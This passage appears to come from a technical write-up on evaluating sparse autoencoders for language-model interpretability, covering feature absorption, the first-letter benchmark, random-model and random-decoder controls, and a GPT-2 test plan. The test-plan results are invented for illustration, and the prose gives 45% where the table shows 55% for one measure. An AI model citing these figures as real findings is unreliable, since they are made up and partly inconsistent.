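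However, Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs. When the tests delete 500 latents, scores fall as an SAE trains, which would mean that training makes it worse. With ten deletions, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on spurious correlation removal than an artificial SAE with perfect directions and perfect firing. Scores on targeted probe perturbation with ten deletions barely correlated with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. The poor results of Residualized SAEs on spurious correlation removal are therefore weaker evidence against them than they seem.

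### The first-letter test

Feature absorption occurs when one feature implies another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show this in *A is for Absorption* with four planted features, one of which fires only when a more common one does. The SAE adds the common feature's direction to the rare feature's latent, so it can represent both features with one active latent instead of two. The common feature's latent then does not fire when the rare feature is present.

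The same pattern appeared in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words that start with S did not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" did. Deleting the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When the "starts with S" direction was first removed from that latent, deleting the latent had almost no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a benchmark. They train a classifier for each first letter on the activations of vocabulary tokens, which gives a direction p for the letter. The latent that best predicts the letter is its main latent, and they add further ones as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03. For every test token that the classifier gets right, they then calculate how much of p the main latents and the other latents contribute. If the main latents contribute less than the activation contains, the score for that token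 is

absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

Otherwise the score is zero. If the main latents contribute 0.6 and others 0.2, absorption is 25%.

This formula fails when a table already contains the token, because the table can supply the whole first-letter direction. Suppose the table contributes 0.97, the main latents 0.02 and other latents 0.01. The score is then 33%, although the latents contribute almost nothing to that direction. If the other latents contribute nothing, the score is a perfect zero, even though the SAE has no useful latent for the letter.

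Counting the table entry as another latent doesn't help, because nearly everything would then count as absorbed. The entry for "short" contains the "starts with S" direction, just as the "short" latent did. The table is still easier to deal with, because a researcher knows that every word's entry contains its first letter, whereas ordinary absorption affects only some words.

The first-letter score is therefore meaningful for a conditioned SAE only if the researcher also reports the table's share of p. Pairs of features that the token doesn't determine are better for testing absorption among the latents. The researcher could plant a common feature and a rarer one that implies it, both spread evenly over many words, and check whether the common feature's latent still fires when the rarer one is present.

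### Random transformers and random dictionaries

Interpretability scores need a control because latents that respond to single tokens are easy to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. They scored each latent by how well a language model could use a description of it to tell which highlighted tokens had actually activated it. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the trained versions scored higher in the smallest models.

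Another control suggests that token identity explains the result. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random embedding at every occurrence of a token, and the scores for the latents' descriptions fell nearly to chance. Latents from models with random weights had still received good descriptions when each token had a consistent embedding.

They also measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over tokens. If q(t) is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the entropy is

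−Σ q(t) log₂ q(t)

The entropy of the tokens a latent fires on is 0 bits if it fires on one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. This entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. Conditioning on the token should raise it, but high entropy alone is weak evidence that conditioning helped, because latents from the random-embedding control had high entropy too. The researcher should count latents that have both high entropy and a good description.

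In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment with Pythia 1B, most measures distinguished the trained model from the random one. SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but only slightly better on interpretability. SAEs on the random model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation.

For this control, the researcher trains both kinds of SAE on a randomized copy of the model, with a new table for that copy. If conditioning improves the latents there as much as in the trained model, the gain probably comes from the statistics of the text and not from anything the model learned.

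Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead, fixing its decoder directions at random values and training everything else. In Gemma 2 2B, this lowered explained variance from 0.85 to 0.57, but single-latent probing accuracy fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. In a milder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Explained variance was then 0.79, and the interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal training.

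The fully random decoder is a better control than the milder version, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. If a known component plus a random dictionary scores about as well as the trained conditioned SAE, that score is weak evidence of what the latents have learned.

### A test plan for one layer

The following plan uses layer 8 of GPT-2 and a token table. All the results in it are invented for illustration.

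The researcher first finds that token identity explains 30% of the variance. They then plant 300 features, 100 each at p = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They train the conditioned SAE and the three ordinary SAEs from the first table on 500 million tokens, with three seeds each. A planted feature counts as recovered if some latent has the right direction and an F1 above 0.8. Finally, they repeat the training on a randomized copy of GPT-2. The results below leave out the ordinary SAE with the same number of parameters, whose results fall between those of the other two.

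| Illustrative result | Ordinary, same latents | Ordinary, same vectors | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, full activation | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Explained variance, remainder | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Added cross-entropy | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Planted features recovered, p = 0.5 | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| Planted features recovered, p = 0.7 | 60% | 65% | 66% |
| Planted features recovered, p = 0.9 | 59% | 65% | 12% |
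| Noun or verb, accuracy with five latents | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Latents with high entropy and a good description | 30% | 25% | 55% |
| The same in the randomized model | 12% | 12% | 14% |

If explained variance and added cross-entropy vary by about 0.01 between seeds, these results give no reason to condition to improve reconstruction. The conditioned SAE clearly beats the ordinary SAE with the same number of latents, but it doesn't clearly beat the one with the same number of vectors. An explained variance of 0.88 on the full activations, with a similar gain on the remainder, would have been a good argument for conditioning.

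The evidence that conditioning improved the list of latents is stronger. The share of latents that have a good description and aren't tied to a few tokens more than doubles, to 45%, but hardly changes in the randomized model. If it had also reached 45% there, the researcher should have discounted most of the gain.

The loss at p = 0.9 could still outweigh this gain. To check, the researcher takes the ordinary SAE's latents that fire on many different tokens and calculates how much of each latent's variance the token explains. If the token explains more than half the variance for only 2% of these latents, few features are at risk, and conditioning is worthwhile for studying context. If the figure is 30%, the table would damage too much of what the researcher wants to find.

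The restoration test can change whether a researcher uses the conditioned latents to study a particular behavior. Suppose the latents alone have a sufficiency of 0.8 on the name task and 0.1 on naming a word's first letter, and adding the table raises both to 0.95. The researcher could then use the conditioned latents to study the name task, but would need to analyze the table or use an ordinary SAE to explain the first-letter task.
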